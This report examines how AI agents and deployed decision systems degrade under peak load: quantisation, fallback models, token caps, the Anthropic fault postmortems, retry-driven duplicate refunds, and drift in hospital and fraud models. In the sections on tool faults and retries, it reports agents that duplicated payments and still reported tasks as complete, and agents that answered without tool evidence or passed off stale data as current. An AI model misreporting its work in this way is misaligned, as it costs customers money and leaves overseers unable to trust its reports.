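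Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to fix the problem by training a small model to favour its first choice more strongly. The share of replies that depended on the batch fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but the model's score on maths problems also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%.

A retailer that rents a model usually can't choose any of these remedies, because the provider runs the servers. Repeatable answers also aren't necessarily better, since a model with fixed arithmetic makes the same mistake every time. They would mainly help staff investigate complaints, by letting them replay a disputed conversation exactly and see whether a corrected instruction changes the outcome.

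### Smaller models, coarser arithmetic and shorter replies

An operator short of computing capacity can cut the work each request takes. One method is quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. A model with 7 billion weights needs 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, and the memory saved can hold more conversations at once. MorphServe, a research design, lowers the precision of part of the model only as load rises. With this design, an agent's answers at busy times come from a slightly different model than the one its owners tested.

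How much accuracy a model loses through quantisation depends on the model and the task. Verma tested a quantised version of Qwen3-14B and found the largest loss on programming problems, but a quantised Mistral model did not show the same pattern. A retailer would have to test the quantised model on its own refund cases.

The number format also affects how often rounding changes a token. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted the tokens that changed between a batch of one and a batch of 32 in three formats. Of 32,640 tokens, none changed with 32-bit numbers, 45 changed with the standard 16-bit format, and 320 changed with bfloat16, a common 16-bit format that keeps fewer digits. The choice of format mattered far more than whether a batch held 16 requests or 64.

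An overloaded system can also send requests to a smaller fallback model, as the one Yu and colleagues built does. Suppose the retailer's usual model gets 8% of refund exceptions wrong, its fallback gets 16% wrong, and the fallback handles 30% of them on the busiest day. The error rate that day would be 10.4% (0.7 × 8% + 0.3 × 16%), which means 960 more mistakes if there are 40,000 refund exceptions.

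The calculation is the same as for the mix effect in request types, with models in place of types. The rise came from the weaker model handling more cases, while neither model got worse. If the log doesn't record which model answered, the rise looks like a within-type change, and staff may waste hours examining the agent's instructions. Even with a complete log, comparing the two models' error rates can mislead, because the fallback model looks better than it is if the system sends it only easy requests.

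An operator can also save computing time by limiting the length of replies. Verma measured the effect on Qwen3-8B with 1,319 school maths problems, changing only the maximum number of tokens.

| Longest reply allowed | Replies cut off | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens | 0.2% | 93.2% |
| 512 tokens | 3.0% | 92.0% |
| 256 tokens | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| 128 tokens | 99.1% | 4.9% |

The first halving of the token limit lowered accuracy by about 1 point, and the second by about 40. An operator who lowered the limit a little and saw no harm could easily lower it too far. In a separate run with a 256-token limit, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning used up all the tokens every time, and only 8.4% of the answers were right. A customer-service reply is usually shorter than a maths solution, but an agent that reasons first could still run out of tokens before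 it calls the refund tool.

Operators can also shorten the input. In a long complaint, this might remove the message where the customer gave the order number or agreed to an exchange, and the agent would then have to ask again or guess.

### Does GPT-4o keep office hours?

Users of commercial models often suspect that quality drops when many people are online. Outside researchers can test this by asking a model the same question at all hours. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) did this in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance and Its Implications for Research*, using a fixed version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They sent it one physics problem ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025 and collected 6,930 answers.

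The problem, from the German Physics Olympiad, asks which of four statements about two batteries and two light bulbs are correct. The model earned a quarter of a point for each statement it judged correctly, so scores ran from 0 to 1. The average was 0.632, with no significant trend over the three months. Scores for individual answers varied a lot, because the researchers had deliberately chosen a problem that the model sometimes got wrong.

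Tschisgale and Wulff averaged the ten scores from each session and used Fourier analysis, which expresses a series of measurements as a sum of regular waves. Six waves stood out, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. Together they accounted for 20.3% of the variance in the session averages. Their sum had a range of 0.139, or about 14% of the scale. The researchers interpret the pattern as a daily rhythm that changes over the week. They suggest that the provider may save computation when demand is high, for instance by sending requests to a quantised model.

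The statistical evidence is much weaker than these figures suggest. The researchers shuffled the session averages 1,000 times and counted a wave as significant if it was stronger in the real data than in 95% of the shuffled versions. They applied this threshold separately to each of about 88 frequencies, so about four would be expected to pass by chance even if there were no rhythm. If the frequencies were independent, six or more would pass by chance about 28% of the time. Two of the six that passed, at 7.3 and 5.5 days, are neighbours on the frequency scale, and the researchers treat them as one broad peak.

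A simpler check also suggests that the apparent rhythm is due to chance. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.260, so chance alone should give averages of ten scores a variance of about 0.260²/10 = 0.0068. The six waves had a combined strength of 0.00139. If that is 20.3% of the total variance, the total is 0.0069, almost exactly the amount expected from chance. If a real rhythm made up a fifth of the variance, the total would have been about 0.0082.

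Fourier analysis describes any series as a sum of waves, even pure noise, so it can attribute a fifth of the variance to six waves when there is no rhythm. Some waves will be stronger than others, and the threshold selects those. The range of 0.139 also exaggerates the effect, because it compares the moments when the six waves happen to reinforce each other most. Each wave alone moved the score by only about 0.015 in either direction. The data could still contain a real swing of that size.

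The timing doesn't fit a daily rhythm especially well. The study found no peak at 24 hours. A daily rhythm that varies over a week should produce peaks near 21 and 28 hours, and the observed peaks were at 21.0 and 30.9 hours. The researchers attribute the mismatch to the limited resolution of their analysis. That is possible, but accepting looser matches also makes it easier to mistake a chance peak for a predicted one.

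Even if the rhythm is real, it does not show that load caused it. Tschisgale and Wulff did not measure load on OpenAI's servers, and they say their explanation is not established. They also did not compare their results with those from a copy of a model running on a private machine with no other users. If such a copy showed the same rhythm, shared servers could not be the cause. They recommend this comparison for future work, along with hourly measurements and more answers per session.

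The study has a further limit for retailers, because it ended four weeks before Black Friday and compared busy and quiet hours only in ordinary weeks. A provider that handles ordinary busy hours without any change in quality might still have to take unusual measures in the last week of November.

### Two sets of faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025. Two of the faults involved systems that handle load.

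From 5 August, the company's software sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. These servers were set up for a coming version that could read up to a million tokens at once, and they gave worse answers to ordinary, shorter requests. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing (how requests are distributed among servers) unexpectedly sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

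The errors were concentrated among certain users, because once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages usually went there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting also varied by supplier. On Amazon's cloud service, which also sells access to Sonnet 4, it peaked at 0.18% of requests. Two retailers using the same model could therefore have had very different experiences in the same hour.

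An engineering change caused this fault, not a surge in demand, and the worst hour fell on a Sunday, when people generally use these services less. The incident still shows that the system for spreading load can lower the quality of answers while the model stays the same. Operators are likely to adjust that system before and during a seasonal peak, so a similar mistake could easily coincide with one.

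Another of the 2025 faults is more closely connected to load. To save time, Anthropic's software used an approximate method to find the most probable next tokens. A bug in the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the problem in Haiku 3.5, a small model, and suspected it in two others.

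This bug was worse than the rounding differences described earlier, because the software could drop the most probable token even when it was far more likely than any other, and improvements elsewhere did not offset these errors. Since batch size varies with load, such a bug might appear only at busy times, or only at quiet ones. Anthropic did not say which batch sizes were affected. A test that sends requests one at a time could miss the bug.

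Anthropic states in the same report that it never lowers a model's quality because of demand, time of day or server load. No outside party has verified this, though the detailed history of the faults makes it more credible than a bare denial. The statement concerns deliberate decisions, so it doesn't rule out bugs or small rounding differences between batches.

The faults lasted for weeks partly because Anthropic's tests did not reveal them. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, which kept test scores close to normal, and early complaints looked like the usual variation in user feedback. The company said it would start running quality tests continuously on its live systems, which is the idea behind a probe set.

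In spring 2026 users complained again, this time mainly about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, two of which were meant to reduce delay. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers. At high effort the model sometimes took so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, the model had been slightly less capable and much faster at medium effort on most tasks. Users disliked the change, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

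The other change meant to save time affected conversations that had been idle for more than an hour. From 26 March, the software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when the user came back, so that the conversation would resume faster and at lower cost. Because of a bug, it kept deleting the reasoning at every later turn. Claude had less and less record of why it had made earlier choices, and it became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. The same kind of fault could affect a retailer's agent when a customer complains about a late parcel in the morning and returns to the conversation in the evening.

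The remaining change was an instruction to write less, with a limit of 100 words on most final replies. Anthropic introduced it on 16 April, after weeks of internal testing had found no problem. The affected models later scored 3% lower on one of a broader set of tests, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic attributes the delays in March to long reasoning and doesn't mention a shortage of servers. The lower setting was the default at all hours, so it is not an example of quality falling when traffic rises. It does show that a provider can accept slightly worse answers in exchange for speed, and an overloaded operator faces the same choice. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API, which other companies' software uses to call the models directly. A retailer whose agent used the API would have noticed no difference unless its own engineers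 had made a similar change to keep replies fast.

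## What do agents do when their tools slow down or fail?

When a tool fails, an agent can try again, use another tool, guess, escalate the case or give up. Recent models usually recover from brief failures that come with a clear error message. They do worse when a tool returns old or incomplete data without an error, or when a payment request gets no reply. In simulations, agents often repeated a payment or message that was only delayed and then reported the task as complete. Retries also add work to a system that is already too busy and can keep it overloaded after the surge has passed.

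### One refund request, four faults

Suppose a customer of the hypothetical retailer bought two lamps, and one arrived broken. She wants a replacement, or a refund if the lamp has sold out. The agent needs five tool calls to read the order, read the carrier's delivery report, check the stock, issue the refund and send a confirmation. It is the evening of Cyber Monday, and all five systems are busy.

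The order database returns a partial record, with the list price of $40 per lamp but not the discount that brought it down to $30. If the agent notices the gap, it can read the record again or escalate. Otherwise, it will refund $10 too much, and the log will show an ordinary completed refund.

The carrier's system then refuses the agent's request because of a rate limit, a cap on how many requests one client may send in a given period. This fault is easier to handle because the agent knows that the carrier did nothing, so it can safely retry later. The refusal often includes a wait time. The agent could also look for the delivery status in another tool. Giving up would be a poor result, but the customer would know about it. If the agent instead guesses that the lamp arrived intact and rejects the claim, the wrong decision looks like any other rejection.

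The stock system is so slow that the shop is using an hour-old copy of its records, which shows three lamps left even though the last one has just sold. An agent that trusts the copy will promise the customer a replacement and close the case, and the customer will find out days later that there isn't one. Retrying doesn't help, because the agent gets the same copy again. To avoid the mistake, the agent would have to notice the record's age or query the warehouse's own system.

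Suppose the agent does find out that the lamp has sold out. It asks the payment service to refund $30, but its software reports a timeout after ten seconds without a reply. The agent doesn't know whether the refund went through. If it gives up, the customer may never get her money, and if it tries again, it may pay her twice. It would also be guessing if it told her the money was on its way.

Tests confirm that agents have more trouble with faults that produce no error message. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) gave five agents, which used small or older models, 120 tasks, each with one faulty tool response. On average, the agents handled 8.6 out of 10 timeouts correctly, but only 5.0 out of 10 outdated records and 4.2 out of 10 empty results. One task asked for India's current population, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure, labelled with its year. Three of the five agents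 reported it as current.

Mazumder and Lia then added software that retried failed calls to the weakest agent. Its score on timeouts rose from 3 out of 10 to 10, but its score on outdated records stayed at 3 or 4 whatever remedy they tried. The researchers used only ten tasks per fault and wrote the faulty-data tasks themselves, but all five agents had the most trouble with those tasks.

Agents sometimes guess even when their tools are working. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, tested agents built on two open OpenAI models. The agent gave a plausible answer without evidence from the tools in 27 of 450 runs with faulty tools and in 21 of 450 runs without faults. One agent converted units from memory, and the model that graded the answers gave it 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for its use of tools. Memory is good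 enough for converting units, but it can't supply data that changes, such as a warehouse's current stock.

### How a retry can pay a refund twice

A timeout on the $30 refund has three possible explanations: the request never reached the payment service, the service paid the refund but its reply got lost, or the request is still waiting in a queue. The agent sees the same timeout in all three cases, but it needs to resend the request only in the first.

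Checking the customer's list of refunds before retrying prevents a double payment if only the reply was lost, but not if the original request is still in the queue. The agent might see an empty list after 15 seconds and send a second request after 20. The original request then goes through after 90 seconds, and the customer is refunded twice, for a total of $60. Overloaded systems typically have long queues, so this kind of double payment is probably more common during a peak.

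Some payment services block a second full refund of the same purchase. That wouldn't stop the mistake here, because the customer paid $60 for the two lamps and a second $30 refund still fits within that amount. Store credit and replacement orders may have no such limit.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in a simulated company with billing, email, support tickets and other services. Li introduced faults into actions such as charging a customer or sending a message, and counted how often the action happened more times than it should have. The table leaves out one model with incomplete data.

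| What happened to the original request | Duplicates, six stronger models | Duplicates, two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Service acted on it, but the reply got lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| Service acted on it, but reported an error | 8% | 47% |
| Still in progress when the timeout came | 56% | 70–71% |
| Network delivered it twice | 74% | 75% |

The stronger models nearly always checked before they retried, which explains their good results when the reply got lost. They did much worse when the request was still in progress, with duplicate rates from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. Waiting didn't help either, since all 123 runs in which the agent waited at least a minute before sending the request again ended in a duplicate.

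Li proves that no amount of checking lets an agent resend every lost request without ever duplicating a delayed one, unless it knows the longest possible delay. Suppose an agent always resends a lost request within a time *T*. Until then, a request delayed by longer than *T* looks exactly like a lost one, so the agent resends it too, and the delayed original then goes through as well.

Letting agents check whether an action went through can even increase duplicates. The stronger models trusted the result of the check and duplicated about 30% of actions, compared with 13% when the tool offered no check and they usually asked a simulated human instead. However, that human always gave the right answer within 15 minutes, which a retailer's staff may not manage on Cyber Monday.

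These percentages depend on the tools in the simulation. Every full refund there was safe to repeat, and the duplicates came mainly from other actions, such as sending emails. When the network delivered a request twice, almost every model had the same duplicate rate, because the agent saw no error and the outcome depended on the tool. The instructions also told the agents to do everything exactly once. When Li removed that sentence, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% in cases where a check could have prevented them.

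The agents' reports were misleading too. In 90% of the 1,279 runs with a duplicate in Li's main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed. A monitor that counts completed tasks would record a double refund as a success.

### A unique key for each refund

A unique request key, called an idempotency key, prevents double payment in all three cases. Before the first attempt, the agent or its software gives the refund a key, such as the order number followed by "broken lamp". The payment service pays the first request it receives with that key and stores the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result and doesn't pay again, so the agent can retry without knowing what happened to the original request.

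In Li's simulation, only some tools accepted such keys. When Li extended them to every action that was unsafe to repeat, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents used the keys in 98% of runs without special instruction. Li also looked at 432 cases in which an agent repeated a delayed request with its original key, and none caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when the agent sent its first request without a key or made up a new key for the retry.

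Small differences in wording can affect whether a model reuses the right key. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave models a valid key and a spare one after a timeout. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the spare was called an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was called a "Candidate recovery key". Two related models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. Leaving the choice to the model is less safe than having ordinary software create one key per refund and attach it to every attempt.

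That software can also cause duplicates, because many programs automatically retry a failed request before the agent learns of the failure. When Li added automatic retries without keys, the share of runs that completed every action exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The agent could not prevent this by checking, because the duplicate already existed by the time it received a reply.

The key has to identify the refund the customer is owed, not just its amount. If the second lamp breaks a week later, she is owed another $30, and a key made only from her name and the amount would block it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) includes the time period in the key, which separates refunds made at different times. But if the software recalculates the key for a late retry, the time period may have changed, and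 the retry counts as a new refund. Storing the key with the customer's claim avoids both problems.

### How many tasks meet a fault, and how many recover

Even rare faults affect many tasks when each task needs several tool calls. If faults are independent, the chance that a task hits at least one fault follows the same formula as the chance that rounding changes a reply, with tool calls in place of tokens. With five calls per task, a 1% fault rate per call affects 4.9% of tasks, and a 20% rate affects 67%. If all 100,000 conversations on the retailer's busiest day needed five calls, about 4,900 would be affected at the lower rate and 67,000 at the higher.

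Real fault rates are hard to find. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) cites a survey by Datadog, a monitoring company, in which 5% of calls to language models returned errors. Tools may fail more or less often than models, but at that rate, 23% of tasks that make five calls would have at least one fault.

During an overload, faults are unlikely to be independent. If one slow database causes most of them, they will cluster in the same minutes and conversations. In the extreme case, either all five calls in a task fail or none do, so a 20% fault rate affects only 20% of tasks. Those tasks are harder to recover, though, because an immediate retry queries the same slow database.

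Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* (January 2026) was an early attempt to measure how well agents recover. It has 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gupta ran each task twice in every setting, with Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. In the runs with faults, he made about one tool call in six fail. The study compared ReAct agents, which alternate between reasoning and tool calls, with Reflexion agents, which also write a critique of their failed attempts before trying again.

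The ReAct agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%) and the Reflexion agents from 35 of 52 (67.3%). Gupta concludes that simpler agents cope better. That may be true, but a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in eight if the two kinds were equally good at recovering.

Gupta also reports that rate limits were the most damaging fault. Agents completed 93.75% of runs with only rate-limit faults, compared with 96.25% with a mixture of faults. Each figure comes from about 80 runs, so the difference is just two runs. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle rate limits differently.

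The study doesn't show whether retries would cause double refunds. When Gupta's software simulated a timeout, it returned an error without running the tool, so a retry was always safe. The agents completed 79 of 80 runs with timeouts, but in a real shop some of the same retries could have paid a customer twice.

Newer models do well on similar tests. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on customer-service and general research tasks. When faults were injected with a probability of 20%, most models were nearly as accurate as without them. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble. In the customer-service tasks, the most common rule violation was a wrong charge or refund.

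Iannillo and colleagues got a very different result. In their tests, faults lowered the average score for completing a task from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, probably because 91% of the faults in their mixture were permanent, so retrying the same tool could not work. They based this mixture on problems that users had reported for public tools, and people are more likely to report a lasting fault than a brief one. Scores fell most on tasks that needed live data, dropping 97% for one gaming-trends service, compared with 19% for unit conversion.

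The larger of the two models, with 120 billion parameters, kept no more of its normal score than the one with 20 billion, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest difference. The software around the model more clearly influenced what the agent did next. One framework, which makes a new plan after each round, usually switched to another tool after a failure. The other two were more likely to stop using tools than to retry.

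A seasonal peak can bring both short faults, such as a rate limit that lifts after a minute, and long ones, such as a payment service that stays down all evening. The results of Rabanser and colleagues are probably a better guide to the rate limit, and the results of Iannillo and colleagues are probably a better guide to the outage.

### Retries that prolong an overload

Each retry gives a busy system more work. Suppose a program makes up to *n* retries and each attempt fails with probability *p*. On average it makes 1 + *p* + … + *p*ⁿ attempts, which equals (1 − *p*ⁿ⁺¹)/(1 − *p*). If a request passes through *d* layers of software that all retry this way, the increases multiply. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) therefore gives an upper limit of ((1 − *p*ⁿ⁺¹)/(1 − *p*))ᵈ for the number of calls that can reach the last layer.

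In the earlier example of five layers with up to three attempts at each, one request led to 243 calls because every attempt failed. The maximum number of calls is much lower when fewer attempts fail.

| Attempts that fail | Most calls per original request, on average |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.05 |
| 10% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 16 |
| 100% | 243 |

Retries that add 5% to the load on an ordinary day could therefore multiply the load by 16 when half of all attempts fail, and a test on a quiet day would not show this.

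An overload can also outlast its cause. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives an example of a system that can handle 300 requests a second and receives 280. A brief fault slows its replies beyond the time limit, so every client sends its request again and the load rises to 560. When the fault ends, the system still receives nearly twice as much work as it can handle, so its replies stay late and the clients keep retrying. If every client sends each request twice, the system can catch up only once new requests fall below 150 a second, about half the level it handled before the fault.

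In *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), Bronson, Charapko and colleagues call this a metastable failure. Drawing on a decade of experience with very large systems, they found that such failures had caused outages of minutes to hours. The cause was often a feature, like retries, that engineers had added to make the system faster or more reliable. In a follow-up study, *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues looked for such failures in public incident reports. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, they studied 22 failures at 11 organisations, and retries helped to sustain more than half. A retailer's systems could likewise stay overloaded after most shoppers have left.

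No published study appears to have measured whether AI agents make such overloads worse, but they might, because they can add calls of their own. An agent that retries adds another layer to the calculation above, which would raise the worst case from 243 calls to 729. A careful agent may also check whether its request went through, which takes another call each time. In Gupta's tests, a fault led to an average of 1.2 extra tool calls for ReAct agents and 1.8 for Reflexion agents. A shopper's own agent could add more by repeatedly asking the retailer's agent about the same order.

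Other factors may limit the damage. A model often takes several seconds to write its next tool call, which spreads retries out. Agents can escalate or stop, whereas a simple program follows its retry rule to the end. Shoppers' agents still account for a tiny share of orders.

The closest evidence comes from *ContinuityBench* (2026), which tested software that switches to another model provider when the usual one fails. In the test, 100 clients switched at the same moment to a provider that accepted only 15 requests a minute. The provider rejected most of their requests, and each rejected client retried after exactly two seconds. The retries therefore arrived together, at a rate of up to 3,000 a minute, and hit the same limit. Adding a random delay to each wait spread the retries out and gave the limit time to reset.

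A fixed rule in the surrounding software caused that failure, and the models did not decide when to retry. To find out whether agents add to an overload, a retailer could compare the number of calls its systems receive per completed order for agents and for people while the systems are slow.

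## What happened to deployed decision systems when conditions changed sharply?

The best-documented cases come from spring 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic changed which patients were in hospital, what people bought and how many staff could check automated decisions. Within weeks, some systems raised far more alerts or made many more mistakes. Others ranked cases about as well as before, but their numbers became less reliable. The case closest to a seasonal peak comes from a study of Belgian card payments, in which the inputs changed with the calendar but the accuracy of fraud detection did not clearly change with them. All these systems were classifiers or forecasting models, which give each case a label or a number. No published report appears to give error rates for AI customer-service agents in the 2025 or 2026 holiday season.

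### Sepsis alerts in 24 hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection. Many American hospitals use a model from Epic, a maker of health-record software, that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted these alerts from November 2019 to April 2020. They applied the same threshold at every hospital, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and lined up the hospitals' records by the date of the first COVID-19 case.

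| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

In the first week after the first case, the number of alerts hardly changed. The share of patients with an alert rose only because the hospitals had fewer patients, partly as a result of cancelling planned operations. By the third week, there were 43% more alerts than before the pandemic and 35% fewer patients. The fall in patient numbers can't explain all of the rise in the share. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the pre-pandemic 953 alerts a day among the remaining 6,634 patients would be 14%, not the observed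 21%. The other 410 alerts a day came either from patients who were sicker than usual or from model errors.

Counting alerts isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 50 of them with sepsis, and its model raises an alert for 60% of the patients with sepsis and 6% of the rest. The share of patients with an alert can rise from 9% to 21% in two different ways.

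| | Before | More sepsis, same model behaviour | Same sepsis, more false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 50 | 280 | 50 |
| Correct alerts | 30 | 168 | 30 |
| False alarms | 57 | 43 | 181 |
| All alerts | 87 | 211 | 211 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 34% | 80% | 14% |

Nurses should trust each alert more if sepsis becomes more common and less if false alarms increase. A real hospital would not see sepsis rise as far as in this example, but more than a quarter of the COVID-19 patients admitted in the first wave moved to intensive care or died. An alert for a patient that ill might have been useful even without a bacterial infection, although many hospitals' procedures for responding to a sepsis alert assume one.

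Wong and colleagues counted patients and alerts but did not measure accuracy or harm. One of the hospitals, at the University of Michigan, had already switched the alerts off in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. In a letter to a medical journal, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the alerts spurious and explain that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, so the same symptoms now required a different answer.

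The letter's account is first-hand, since one of its authors chairs the committee that made the decision, but it gives no count of false alarms. Wong and colleagues, including one of the same researchers, wrote more cautiously a few months later that such a shift could have caused the increase. The hospital may have been right to stop the alerts in either case, since even correct alerts can disrupt a ward with too few staff to respond. Nurses there had described the number of alerts as untenable, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

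These figures are for an older version of the product. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found that Epic's second version, which hundreds of American hospitals use, did better than the original on every measure, but its performance still varied widely between institutions.

### Scores that still ranked patients well

The US Veterans Health Administration scores more than five million patients by their risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. Several of its offices treat the top tenth as high-risk. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) measured the scores' accuracy. They used the original formula to recalculate every patient's score for each December from 2016 to 2020, then checked what had happened to the patients by the following March.

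None of the researchers' six measures changed significantly between the 2016 and 2018 scores. Over the whole period, however, the share of high-risk patients who were hospitalised or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The researchers estimate that this period added 18,288 false positives. An audit of overall accuracy would have missed the change, because the algorithm classified 89.9% of patients correctly in both 2016 and 2020.

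The published rates suggest that nearly all of the four-point fall came from bad outcomes becoming rarer, and hardly any from worse ranking. Bad outcomes fell from 3.76% of all patients to 2.97%, but the top tenth always contains a tenth of the patients, however healthy they are. In 2016, the algorithm put 48.4% of the patients with a bad outcome in the top tenth. If it had done exactly as well in 2020, 14.4% of the patients in the top tenth would have had a bad outcome (0.484 × 2.97 ÷ 9.99). The lower rate of bad outcomes would also explain why the drift remained when the researchers retrained the algorithm without the inputs that had changed most.

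Kolla and colleagues link the drift to the pandemic, but the timing fits only partly. They report that 18.4% of the high-risk patients from December 2018 had a bad outcome, compared with 15.7% of those from December 2019. The 90-day follow-up for the 2019 group ended in March 2020, so the pandemic could have affected only the last few weeks. They list other possible reasons for a change in the recorded rate, including better data and new diagnostic criteria.

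The researchers didn't measure harm to patients, but they tracked the effect on one of the organisation's quality measures, the share of high-risk patients who receive palliative care. That share barely changed, from 2.9% for the 2018 scores to 2.8% for the 2020 scores, but the share of false positives among the high-risk patients who received that care rose from 61% to 69%.

A similar gap between ranking and counting appeared in an emergency department in Western Australia. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on visits from 2016 and 2017 to predict which patients the hospital would admit, then tested it quarter by quarter on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. The simulation used old records, and the hospital did not act on the predictions.

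AUROC, the usual measure of ranking, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen admitted patient a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who went home. It rose from 0.860 in the training period to an average of 0.875 afterwards, so the model ranked patients slightly better. But its forecast of the number of beds needed was wrong by an average of 7.4 a day, about 12% of the hospital's roughly 62 daily emergency admissions. The error had been close to zero in the training period, though a model is expected to do well on the data used to build it.

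Both results can be true at once. If a hospital starts admitting fewer patients of every kind, the scores can still rank patients correctly while their sum, which is the forecast number of beds, becomes too high. A retailer that plans staffing from forecast escalations would face the same problem, and a ranking test would not reveal it.

The model did worst in the first quarter of 2022, during the state's first major COVID-19 wave. Retraining it every six months cut the average error to 4.0 beds, and retraining every three months did no better. Even with retraining, the error grew over the years, perhaps because each retraining used all the earlier data, which reduced the influence of recent changes.

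Neither study shows whether accuracy changes with the season. Kolla and colleagues used one score a year, always from December, which they say leaves out any seasonal movement. Williams and colleagues had quarterly results but analysed them as a trend over years.

### Card payments that follow the calendar

Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019), in *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, studied changes that were predictable from the calendar. Their data covered in-store payments with Belgian credit cards from 1 March to 31 May 2015. They treated two days as different to the extent that a computer could tell their payments apart.

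For each of the 4,186 possible pairs of the 92 days, the researchers trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to identify which day a payment came from. They trained it on 20,000 payments from each day and tested it on 5,000 others from each. Its inputs included the cardholder's age, gender and bank, the amount, the type of shop, the country, and whether the customer had entered a PIN or paid contactlessly.

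They scored each test with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

For two days, A and B, TP and TN are the numbers of payments correctly assigned to A and to B, and FP and FN are the numbers wrongly assigned to A and to B. Random guessing scores about 0 and a perfect classifier scores 1. A classifier that correctly assigns 70% of each day's payments scores 0.4.

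The researchers treated this score as the distance between two days and grouped the days by agglomerative clustering. The method starts with every day in a group of its own and repeatedly merges the groups that are closest together. They settled on four groups, partly because further splits made much less difference and partly because they had already seen four groups when they looked at the distances. That second reason makes the match with the calendar a little less independent than it sounds, but the match is still striking:

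- ordinary working days
- Saturdays and most Fridays
- Sundays and public holidays, when shops are shut
- weekdays in the Easter school holidays

The exceptions were the day before Labour Day, a Thursday, and the day before Ascension Day, a Wednesday, which were both grouped with the Fridays and Saturdays. Belgians apparently shopped on the eve of a public holiday much as they did before a weekend.

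To find out whether these changes in inputs mattered for catching fraud, Lucas and colleagues gave a fraud classifier the type of day as an extra input and tested it on five separate weeks. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how much fraud a classifier finds and how many of its alarms are correct across all thresholds. The average rose from 0.199 to 0.204, with gains in three weeks and losses in two. The researchers warn that the average gain might disappear in a system with better inputs.

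The test gave the extra input little chance to help at Easter. Each classifier learned from seven days of payments, skipped the next seven to imitate the week or so that investigators need to confirm a fraud, and was then tested on the seven after that. For both Easter weeks, the training days came before the school holidays, so the classifier had no school-holiday weekdays to learn from. A retailer's fraud model that learns only from recent weeks would likewise have no Black Friday payments to learn from.

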